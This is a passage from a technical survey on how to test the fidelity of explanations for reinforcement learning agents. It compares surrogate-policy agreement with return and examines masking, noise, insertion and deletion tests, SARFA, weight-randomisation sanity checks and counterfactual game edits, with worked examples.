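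Agreement can also stay almost constant while performance varies greatly. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) extracts surrogates from an agent that commands eight marines in the game StarCraft II. It compares DAgger and VIPER with its own method, FIPE, which trains surrogates for both reward and fidelity.

| Method and surrogate | Agreement | Games won |
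|---|---|---|
| VIPER, decision tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger, decision tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, decision tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |

The agreement rates lie within 2.6 points of each other, while the win rates range from almost zero to nearly 80%. The surrogate with the highest agreement won fewer than a third as many games as the best player.

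The power-grid surrogates of Dmitruka and Freivalds show the reverse, with different agreement rates but almost the same performance. The decision tree's agreement rate was 15 points higher than the random forest's, but the tree earned a mean reward of 5,584 and the forest 5,581. Over 100 episodes, the tree kept the grid running for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804. Given these results, the two policies probably did nearly the same thing once they were in control, and the difference in agreement is a poor measure of that similarity.

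Both also beat the agent, which earned 4,530 and completed the full three weeks in 37 episodes, compared with 59 for each surrogate. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The agent had not finished learning. It also sampled its actions, so it sometimes took a poor one, whereas the surrogates always made the same choice in a given state. The training data came only from stressed states, where decisions matter most. Trees may also suit the on-off variables that describe the grid's connections. Running the agent with its most likely action every time would show how much of the gain comes from removing randomness.

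Ringer and Tokic (2026) report a similar surprise in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, where they turned ten trained agents into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On LunarLander, the tree earned 233 on average and its teacher only 149. They suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they didn't test this. Another teacher, trained with a different algorithm on a version of LunarLander with continuous engine thrust, earned 262 and its tree 236. The first teacher may have been weak enough for an imperfect copy to improve on it. For two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the trees earned only 56% and 46% of what their teachers did, probably because 1,024 leaves were too few. Ringer and Tokic report no agreement rates, so readers can't tell whether the LunarLander tree differs from its teacher on a few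 important decisions or on most decisions.

Older studies show the same pattern. Bewley reviews a 2019 study in which Coppens and colleagues trained trees to match an agent in a Mario game. The trees' reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and increasing the depth from 6 to 7, which doubles the size of the tree, brought no improvement. In Bewley's own earlier work with driving policies, the largest trees matched the original policy in more than 99.9% of unseen test states, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

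A surrogate may also perform as well as the agent but behave differently. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) studied CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A policy graph describes each state with a few readable statements, such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is moving right", and records how often the agent takes each action under each description. To check the graphs, they turned them into policies that always take the agent's most frequent action for the current description.

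Across 105 agents with different amounts of training, the agents kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of runs and the graph policies in 78.16%, so the graphs look nearly perfect when judged by return. Their behaviour in individual runs was much less similar. Climent and colleagues tested all policies on the same random scenarios and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the average cart movement of agent and graph. The graph policies also did better than the agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, so they must have done worse than the agents trained for longer, or the overall averages would not be so close. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graphs give a rough account of an agent's general strategy but may not explain its behaviour in a particular run.

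### Replacing the agent or revealing its faults

If the surrogate will replace the agent, return is the right test. After their LunarLander result, Qian and colleagues treat return as the primary measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic. This makes sense for choosing a controller, but less so for their other aim, which is to make the original agent's decisions transparent.

For that purpose, a high return can be misleading. Suppose the robot's network lets the battery run flat on one day in fifty, and a tree that imitates it never does. The tree earns more, but an engineer who reads it to find out why robots keep stopping in the street will find no rule that explains the stops. Likewise, a tree that earned 233 cannot fully explain why Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander agent earned only 149, because at least part of what lowered the agent's return is missing from the tree.

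In the grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds also tested which inputs each policy depended on. The agent relied mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while both surrogates relied mostly on how the equipment was connected. An operator who read the tree would get good switching rules but a wrong idea of which inputs the agent mostly relies on.

Return is also an imprecise measure of safety, even when the surrogate is meant to replace the agent. In one scenario, the grid's decision tree completed the episode but briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the total reward stayed high, even though the overload would matter to anyone deploying the tree.

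How a tree is best pruned depends on whether it will be run or used to inspect the teacher. The best of Ringer and Tokic's methods removes the least-visited nodes first and accepts each cut if the return stays above a set minimum. For the continuous LunarLander, this reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves and a return of 236.5 to 32 leaves and 206.4, although returns dipped to 136.8 along the way. The smaller tree keeps most of the return, which suits someone who wants to run it. The same procedure is risky for someone inspecting the teacher, because it cuts the branches for rare situations first and doesn't check whether the remaining branches still match the teacher in those situations.

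Fidelity was the right aim in the drone study because the networks were going to fly the drones, and the trees existed only so that a program could check properties such as the chance of a collision. A tree safer than its network would have given false assurance. The researchers also included the trees' mistakes in the model they checked. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability equal to that leaf's accuracy on held-out data, and otherwise takes a random action. They then tested the networks directly, a step that agreement alone could not replace.

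Bewley goes further and argues that someone interpreting an agent should not run the surrogate as a policy at all, which seems too strict. The first policy graphs in Climent and colleagues' study often let the pole fall, and this led the researchers to a gap that no human reader had noticed. Their ten statements could not describe a pole that leans but is stable because the cart is moving. Adding two statements fixed the problem. Running a surrogate is therefore a useful way to detect differences. Two policies that earn clearly different returns from the same starting states must act differently somewhere, but equal returns do not show that they act the same.

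### Methods that optimise both

Bewley, following Zhou, holds that there is "no coherent halfway point" between training a surrogate to agree with the agent and training it to achieve high return. Some methods nevertheless train for both, and their results could be used to test the claim.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) derives its method from a lower bound on the difference in return. Write J for expected return and A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) for the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than following the agent. Then

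J(surrogate) − J(agent) ≥ E[A(s, a)] − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) × D²,

where the expectation is over the states the agent visits and the actions the surrogate takes there. D is the largest distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The first term favours good actions and the second favours imitation.

The bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the constant in front of D² is 495,000. If both policies are deterministic and choose different actions in a single state, D is 2, and the bound allows a loss of almost two million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100. In practice, the researchers use a less strict measure of distance and set its weight by hand.

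The method was tested on a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions, many of which apply the same force. Imitation alone produced a linear policy close to the agent. Adding the advantage term raised the average return and made it less variable, because that term does not penalize picking a different number with the same effect. In Mountain Car, where small errors do little harm, imitation alone was enough.

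The apparent success of this compromise comes from experiments that avoided the conflict Zhou described. Their agents always take the action with the highest Q-value. No other action can have a positive advantage under those same Q-values, so neither term ever rewards the surrogate for correcting the agent. The conflict appears when the values come from a better source. Suppose the robot delivers at 25% battery even though recharging is worth 5 and delivering 3. With accurate values, recharging has an advantage of +2, so one term rewards the surrogate for recharging and the other for delivering. The weight between the terms determines whether the surrogate reproduces the agent's fault or corrects it, and a person reading the finished surrogate can't tell which has happened.

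Liu and colleagues' method, FIPE, is more exposed to this problem because it uses the returns from actual episodes. It subtracts a penalty for differing from the agent, η(π − π̂)², from the return and keeps whichever candidate surrogate scores higher. In a smaller StarCraft battle with three marines, FIPE's tree had 89.3% agreement with the agent and won 87.7% of games, beating DAgger's and VIPER's trees on both measures. The next best figures were 71.7% and 77.8%. This doesn't refute Bewley, because a surrogate that is poor at both imitating and winning can improve at both for a long time before getting better at one makes it worse at the other.

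The overall score is harder to defend because it averages agreement and reward, with reward rescaled to the same range. A surrogate with 0.9 for agreement and 0.3 for reward gets 0.6, and so does one with 0.3 for agreement and 0.9 for reward. The score therefore doesn't help an inspector, who would want the first surrogate, or a company looking for a controller, which would want the second.

Training a surrogate for fidelity can still take return into account without sacrificing fidelity. VIPER's training loss weights each disagreement with the agent by the state's criticality, or how much the choice of action there can affect return. The loss reaches zero only if the surrogate agrees with the agent in every state with nonzero weight, so correcting the agent's mistakes never lowers it.

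Some users don't fit neatly into either of Bewley's two groups. A grid operator might want to replace a network with a tree but keep the behaviour that control-room staff have learned to expect. That aim is coherent if the operator first discards every tree that earns less reward than the network, then chooses the remaining tree that agrees with the network most.

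## Testing whether the features marked important drive the agent's choice

An attribution doesn't choose actions, so it has no agreement rate and earns no return. To test how it ranks the features, an evaluator alters some of them and reruns the agent:

1. Take a state and rank its features by attribution score.
2. Alter the k features at the top of the ranking, or the k at the bottom, and leave the rest alone.
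3. Run the agent on the altered state, and record whether its action changes or how far its output moves.
4. Average over many states, then repeat for other values of k and average over those too.

If the ranking reflects how much the agent relies on each feature, altering the top features should affect its choice a lot and altering the bottom ones should affect it little. Averaging over k, the number of features altered, prevents an explainer from scoring well if it finds the most important feature but puts the rest in the wrong order.

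### Masking tests and noise tests

XRL-Bench, the 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, uses two kinds of alteration. A masking test replaces features with a fixed value, here zero, and checks whether the agent still picks the same action. A noise test adds small Gaussian noise to the features and measures how far the agent's output for the chosen action moves. Write s⁰ for a state after masking, s′ for a state after adding noise, and f for the output. Then

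share of unchanged actions = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[π(s⁰) = π(s)]

prediction gap = E[|f(s) − f(s′)|].

Applying each formula to the top k and the bottom k features gives four measures:

| Measure | Formula | Features altered | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (accuracy, important features masked) | Share of unchanged actions | Top k | Lower |
| AUM (accuracy, unimportant features masked) | Share of unchanged actions | Bottom k | Higher |
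| PGI (prediction gap, important features) | Prediction gap | Top k | Higher |
| PGU (prediction gap, unimportant features) | Prediction gap | Bottom k | Lower |

Xiong and colleagues describe AUM in words as a measure of disparity between the two outputs, but a higher score can be better only if AUM measures agreement.

AIM and AUM lie between 0 and 1, but PGI and PGU have the units of the agent's output, so they are not comparable between agents. If a designer multiplied all rewards by ten, an agent's Q-values and its PGI would grow tenfold even if its behaviour stayed the same. The noise test comes from work on classifiers, where this problem is smaller. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, add noise to every feature outside the top k and average the change in a predicted probability, which can't exceed 1.

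The noise test also covers only states close to the original one. Suppose the delivery robot recharges below 30% battery and its output is constant above that level. At 50% battery, noise of one percentage point doesn't change the output, so PGI is zero even for an explanation that correctly marks the battery as important. Masking the battery reading with zero, however, would change the action.

### A worked example

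An agent moves right if the score 3a − 2b + 0.5c is positive and left if it is negative. In the current state a = b = c = 1, so the score is 1.5 and the agent moves right. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives:

| Feature set to zero | New score | Change in score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1.5 | 3 | Left |
| b | 3.5 | 2 | Right |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | Right |

Features b and c are equally unimportant under the masking test, because removing either one leaves the action unchanged. But b is four times as important as c under a test based on the score. Both results are correct. Feature b pushes the agent towards left, so removing it changes the score a lot but only makes the agent more inclined to go right, which it had already chosen. The evaluator has to decide whether "important" means able to change the action or able to change the score.

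The disagreement also affects how to rank the features. The contributions are 3, −2 and 0.5. Ranked by size, the order is a, b, c. Ranked with their signs, it is a, c, b. The table gives the four measures for each order, averaged over k = 1 and k = 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. (At k = 3 the order makes no difference.)

| | By size (a, b, c) | With sign (a, c, b) |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, lower is better | 0.5 | 0 |
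| AUM, higher is better | 1 | 1 |
| PGI, higher is better | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| PGU, lower is better | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Ordering by size does worse on AIM because masking a and b together leaves a score of 0.5, and the agent moves right again. It does better on both noise measures because b changes the output more than c does.

Xiong and colleagues compute every measure with both orders and report the better result. Here they would report an AIM of 0 and a PGI of 0.26, although no single order gives both values. The practice also puts two of the seven explainers in XRL-Bench at a disadvantage, because they give only positive scores, so their two orders are identical and there is no better result to choose.

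### What XRL-Bench found

Four of the six environments in XRL-Bench represent the state as a list of numbers: Cart Pole (4 features), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions. In the other two, Breakout and Pong, the state is an image of the screen.

DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients calculate a feature's influence from gradients, which measure how fast the network's output changes as the feature changes. Perturbation saliency, from Greydanus and colleagues, blurs part of the input. SARFA also perturbs the input but looks for effects specific to the chosen action. TabularLIME fits a simple linear model to the agent's outputs around one state. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, trains an ensemble of trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for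 the trees.

Their results for Cart Pole were:

| Explainer | AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
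| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

And for Dunk City Dynasty:

| Explainer | AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.662 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 | 0.493 | 0.790 | 0.712 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.326 | 0.523 | 0.766 | 0.690 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.323 | 0.522 | 0.808 | 0.688 |
| SARFA | 0.361 | 0.709 | 0.952 | 0.665 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.364 | 0.687 | 0.951 | 0.680 |
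| TabularLIME | 0.215 | 0.779 | 0.954 | 0.274 |

The tables have no row for a random ranking, but its top k and bottom k features would both be random sets, so AIM and AUM would have the same expected value, as would PGI and PGU. By this rough standard, SARFA and TabularLIME did no better than chance on the Cart Pole masking test, because masking their top features left the action unchanged slightly more often than masking their bottom ones. In Flappy Bird, the same was true of every explainer except TabularSHAP.

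TabularSHAP has the best masking scores in both tables, but in Cart Pole its PGI is lower than its PGU, meaning that noise on the features it ranks as unimportant changed the agent's output more than noise on those it ranks as important. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise test, which they say lacks a solid theoretical basis. Another possible reason is that TabularSHAP's trees are trained on the agent's actions, not its Q-values. They may identify the features that determine the action, which improves the masking scores, but miss those that only change the Q-values.

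Later work doesn't settle which explainer is best. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested three gradient-based explainers on neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Masking the stop with the highest attribution changed the network's decision in about 47% to 52% of steps. The three explainers' rates were within 0.02 of each other, so the test couldn't show which was right when they disagreed about which kind of feature mattered most. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores fidelity without masking in its benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. A language model reads a text explanation of a game-playing agent, and the score measures how well the model then predicts the agent's decision in a state it has not seen. The benchmark uses attributions only as raw material for the text and treats them as useful but potentially noisy.

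### Insertion and deletion curves

With images, evaluators usually alter pixels step by step and plot the result. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such curves for image classifiers. For the deletion curve, the evaluator removes pixels, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. The probability should drop quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion curve, the evaluator starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

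Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.9, and an evaluator deletes the image in thirds. With one saliency map the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With another it falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The areas under the curves are 0.30 and 0.63, so the first map is better. Some papers report the area *over* the curve, for which higher is better. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, define this version as

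AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ (f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)),

averaged over all images, where L is the number of steps, xᵏ is the image after k steps and the sum runs from k = 1 to L. The two maps score 0.55 and 0.30. An evaluator can also delete the least important pixels first, in which case a low AOPC is good.

### Altered states the agent never meets

Masking creates inputs that may never occur when the agent runs. If an evaluator replaces the delivery robot's distance to the charger with zero, the input indicates that the robot is at the charger, not that the distance is unknown. In Cart Pole, setting the pole's angle to zero means that the pole is upright. An upright pole is ordinary, but the agent may never have encountered one with a high falling speed. On a game screen, a black square may look like nothing in the game.

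If the agent's action changes on such an input, the masked feature may have been important, or the agent may have reacted to a state outside its experience. In XRL-Bench's results for Pong, for example, AUM was between 0.15 and 0.17 for all five explainers tested on images, and AIM was between 0.11 and 0.15. The agent has six actions, so a random choice would match its original choice about one time in six. Its choice after masking matched about that often, even when the masked pixels were ones the explainer had marked unimportant.

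*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this objection by calling an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of altering the input and the model's training included inputs altered in that way. Few reinforcement learning agents meet the second condition, though a designer could meet it by hiding random features during training. The test would then describe an agent that has learned to cope with missing features, and that agent may rely on different features from the original.

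### The choice of fill value

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant grey for the deletion curve, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For the insertion curve, they started from a blurred image, because sharp-edged regions on a blank canvas can look like objects. For instance, a classifier might label an oval patch as a balloon.

Which explainer scores best can depend on what fills the hidden parts of the screen. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran insertion tests on agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states per game. They started from either a black screen or random pixels and revealed about 1.2% of the screen at a time. At each step they recorded the agent's output for the action it had chosen on the full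 screen.

They recorded two versions of that output, the Q-value (divided by its value on the full screen) and the advantage, which they computed as the Q-value minus the average Q-value of all actions. The explainers included RISE, which averages the agent's responses to thousands of random masks, and occlusion sensitivity, which covers one square at a time. These are some of the results for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

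| Output and starting screen | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.01 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

On Q-values, occlusion sensitivity did much better than a random ranking when the screen started black, but worse when it started as random pixels. In Space Invaders and Frostbite, a random ranking beat every explainer on the advantage when the screen started as random pixels. These differences are small compared with the variation between states, so the test couldn't distinguish the explainers from chance.

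The score of 3.08 is a reason for caution. The Q-value on the full screen counts as 1, so the agent valued partly revealed screens, on average, at about three times the full screen. An explainer gets a high score if it reveals pixels in an order that makes the agent overrate incomplete screens. Huber (2024) describes a related problem in his dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He tried rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1, but the agents sometimes valued the fully masked screen above the full one, which turned the rescaled curve upside down.

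Tomsett and colleagues found similar problems outside reinforcement learning. They tested four explainers and an edge detector on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the measured fidelity changed significantly. The ranking of the explainers also often differed from one photograph to the next. An average over thousands of states may still show which explainer is better overall, but a fidelity score for a single saliency map is much less reliable.

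### Tests that resemble the explainer

Occlusion sensitivity covers part of the screen and records how much the agent's output falls. A deletion test does almost the same thing, so it is biased toward occlusion sensitivity. For this reason, Huber and colleagues used only an insertion test.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion instead, because deletion starts from the real image and at least its early steps stay close to the inputs the network was trained on, while insertion starts far from them. The paper also reports that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. Both arguments are sound, so there is good reason to run both tests.

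Dropping the deletion test didn't solve the problem Huber and colleagues had identified. Occlusion sensitivity scored well on the black screen when its own squares were also black. When they changed the squares to grey, its Q-value score in Pac-Man with random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98, and its score on the black screen fell to about the level of a random ranking. The explainers also benefited from their settings, because Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 combinations for those that scored well on the insertion test itself. This gave every explainer a fair chance, but a user who chose settings in some other way would probably get worse scores.

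The noise test has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues suggest that TabularLIME did well on PGI and PGU because, like those measures, it perturbs features and tracks the output for one chosen action. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test of whether the attribution scores add up to the change in the model's output. Some explainers pass this test by construction.

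### Reading one action's value or all of them

A feature can change the agent's output without affecting its choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every White move worse. Iyer and colleagues (2018) measured the fall in the chosen move's Q-value, so their method marks White's queen as important. Removing one of Black's pawns leaves the bishop move as good as before but improves a different move. Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in the whole policy, so their method marks the pawn as important.

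Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to ignore both pieces. For a chosen action â, it works as follows:

1. Turn the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a).
2. Remove a feature to get the state s′, and compute the fall in the chosen action's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Leave out â, turn the other actions' Q-values into shares in the same way, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between their shares after and before the removal. Set K = 1/(1 + D).
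4. Score the feature by the harmonic mean of the two numbers, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either number is low.

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 5, 4 and 3, and the agent chooses the first. Removing a piece could have these effects:

| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | Fall in chosen Q | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moves get worse | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move gets worse | 2, 4, 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
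| Another move gets better | 5, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.36 |

SARFA separates the first two cases, which look identical from the chosen action's Q-value alone. It does less well on the third, where the piece still scores half as much as the one that does support the move. Without K the score would be 0.39, so K barely lowers it here.

If there are only two actions, K has no effect. Excluding the chosen action leaves a single alternative with a share of 1 both before and after, so D is always 0 and K is always 1. Cart Pole and Flappy Bird each have two actions, so SARFA's poor scores there come from a version that uses only half of its design.

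SARFA also misses features that count against the chosen action, such as b in the earlier example, because removing them makes Δp negative. Since it works by removing things, it can't show that an empty square mattered.

Puri and colleagues compared SARFA's maps with the pieces that chess experts had marked in 100 puzzles, and also found that the maps helped players solve puzzles. Neither result measures fidelity, because the chess program being explained may rely on different pieces than a human expert does.

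Huber and colleagues' results suggest that SARFA does what it was designed to do. With a black starting screen, it had the best advantage score in three of the four games but was never the best on Q-values. None of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the on-screen game score, which all the other explainers regularly marked. The game score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but gives little information about which way to move. Leaving it out will therefore lower SARFA's result when evaluators record Q-values, but not when they record the advantage.

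### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a check that doesn't alter the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. If a map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Some popular explainers for image classifiers failed. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals, gave nearly the same maps after every weight had been randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Plain gradients passed. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and a rank correlation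 that ignored the signs of the scores stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

The check's result can also depend on the images. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, whatever the network's weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the answer. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the right object.

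Huber and colleagues applied the weight check to their Atari agents, again with 1,000 states per game. Most of the explainers depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods for classifiers do. The exception was Greydanus and colleagues' method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Measuring the effect on the chosen action alone, instead of on all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the weights. This is good evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism, and it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of which pixels should matter.

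LIME's maps were suspiciously similar on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps. LIME divides the screen into regions before it queries the agent, so all its maps of a given screen share the same edges. The high similarity therefore comes from a flaw in the measure and probably not from one in LIME.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* repeats the masking test on untrained networks with random weights. Masking the top-ranked stop changed 47% to 49% of decisions in the trained networks and 12% to 27% in the untrained ones. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the maps, because a trained network's decisions may change more often when any stop is masked, important or not.

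The weight check is easy to pass. A map of random dots would pass if the weights determined where the dots appear. So Huber and colleagues use the check only to detect explainers that don't work at all.

### Changing the game

All the tests so far evaluate the saliency map itself, but people usually want to draw a conclusion from it, such as "the agent aims at the gap in the wall". That conclusion can be false even if the map is accurate. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In 40 of them, the researchers inferred something about what the agent had learned. They backed only three with a further experiment or observation. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

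Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: if a certain object is salient, then the agent has learned a certain concept, which leads to a certain behaviour. To test such claims, they changed the game, using a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game draws the new screen, so the agent sees a complete, normal-looking image instead of one with part of it missing. They tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map, on one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game.

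In Breakout, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often dig a tunnel through one side. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, which might suggest that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall sideways, expecting the bright spot to move with the tunnel. It faded when they shifted the wall left and grew stronger when they shifted it right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The agent had therefore learned something tied to a place on the screen rather than a general rule about tunnels.

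In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, with 50 runs of each. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly changed the saliency of the score. For saliency maps that mask whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

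In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to attend to nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. In the blur-based maps, saliency was weakly related to distance and tended to be higher for closer enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. This relationship mostly disappeared when Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions.

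They conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. This is convincing for claims about concepts and strategies, but less so for claims about which pixels matter. A map that highlights a tunnel on one side and not on the other may accurately reflect an agent that treats the two sides differently. In Amidar, the maps marked the score as important, and altering the score did hurt the agent's performance. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the maps how the agent uses the score or how much worse it would perform without it.

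Changing the game takes more work than masking because someone has to write each claim by hand and the evaluator needs a simulator whose state can be set directly. This would be easy for the delivery robot. To test the claim that it recharges because its battery is low, an engineer could set the battery to 25% and then to 60%, keep everything else the same, and see whether it recharges in each case.

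## Testing explanations of episodes, expected rewards, counterfactuals and text

An evaluator can test a claim about one decision by setting the robot's battery to 25% and watching whether the robot recharges. Many explanations include claims about later events, such as which moments decided an episode's outcome or what rewards an action will bring. The evaluator can check those claims only by letting the episode continue.

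*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) gives an example from video streaming, where an agent chooses the picture quality of the next few seconds of video. In two states with similar recent network conditions, the agent chose medium quality in one and high quality in the other. The explainer LIME marked the same inputs as important in both states: recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video, and the amount of video already downloaded. It also marked the same inputs for the quality the agent had rejected.

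These attributions might pass a masking test, because the agent may well rely on those inputs, but the operator can't learn from them why the two choices differed. The operator can learn this from a forecast of the consequences, in which high quality was likely to make the video stall in the first state but not in the second. Patel and colleagues show this for only two states and one attribution method, and only suspect that other attribution methods would do no better.

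### Decisive time steps

Some explanations list the time steps that decided an episode. To test such a list, an evaluator replaces the agent's actions at those steps and measures how far the return falls:

1. Run the agent and have the explainer score every time step.
2. Pick the K steps with the highest scores.
3. Run the agent again from the same starting states, but with random actions at those K steps.
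4. Subtract the new average return from the original one.
5. Do the same with K steps picked at random, for comparison.

Cheng and colleagues describe the core of this procedure as the common way to measure fidelity, and cite EDGE (2021) and StateMask (2023) as examples. EDGE fits a statistical model to recorded episodes to estimate how each state relates to the final reward. StateMask learns when random actions do not lower the return. An evaluator can also replace the actions at the lowest-scoring steps, which should barely change the return.

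In the delivery robot example, the fork comes at step 60 of 100. A wrong turn there changes the return from 10 to −10, and a random action is wrong half the time. We assume that a wrong action at any other step does no harm. One explainer picks steps 58 to 62. Another picks the last five steps, because the reward arrives there.

| Steps replaced | Average return | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|
| 58 to 62 | 0 | 10 |
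| 96 to 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Five at random | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The random steps lower the return somewhat because they include the fork in 5% of trials. With K = 50, they would include it half the time and lower the return by 5 on average, so an explainer whose steps also lowered it by 5 would be no better than random. Testing a single K is also too coarse. With K = 5, the test can't detect that four of the steps from 58 to 62 don't matter, but repeating it with K = 1 shows whether the explainer ranks the fork first.

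The fall in return also depends on the replacement action. If the evaluator always forced the wrong turn at the fork, the return would fall by 20 instead of 10, so results from papers that use different replacements aren't comparable.

Steps can also matter only in combination. Suppose the robot passes two chargers and has to stop at one of them. Replacing its decision at either charger doesn't change the outcome, because it stops at the other, but replacing both leaves it with a flat battery. An evaluator who alters one step at a time would wrongly conclude that neither decision mattered.

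Altering several steps in one run causes a different problem: after the first random action, the robot may be somewhere else, so step 62 may no longer contain the situation the explainer scored. StateMask's second network can score the states of the new run as they arise, but a fixed list of step numbers is based only on the original run.

The test also favours StateMask because StateMask, like the test, scores a step by how random actions there affect the reward. Deletion tests favour occlusion sensitivity over other methods because of the same kind of overlap. The comparison would be fairer if the test forced a different but plausible action instead of a random one.

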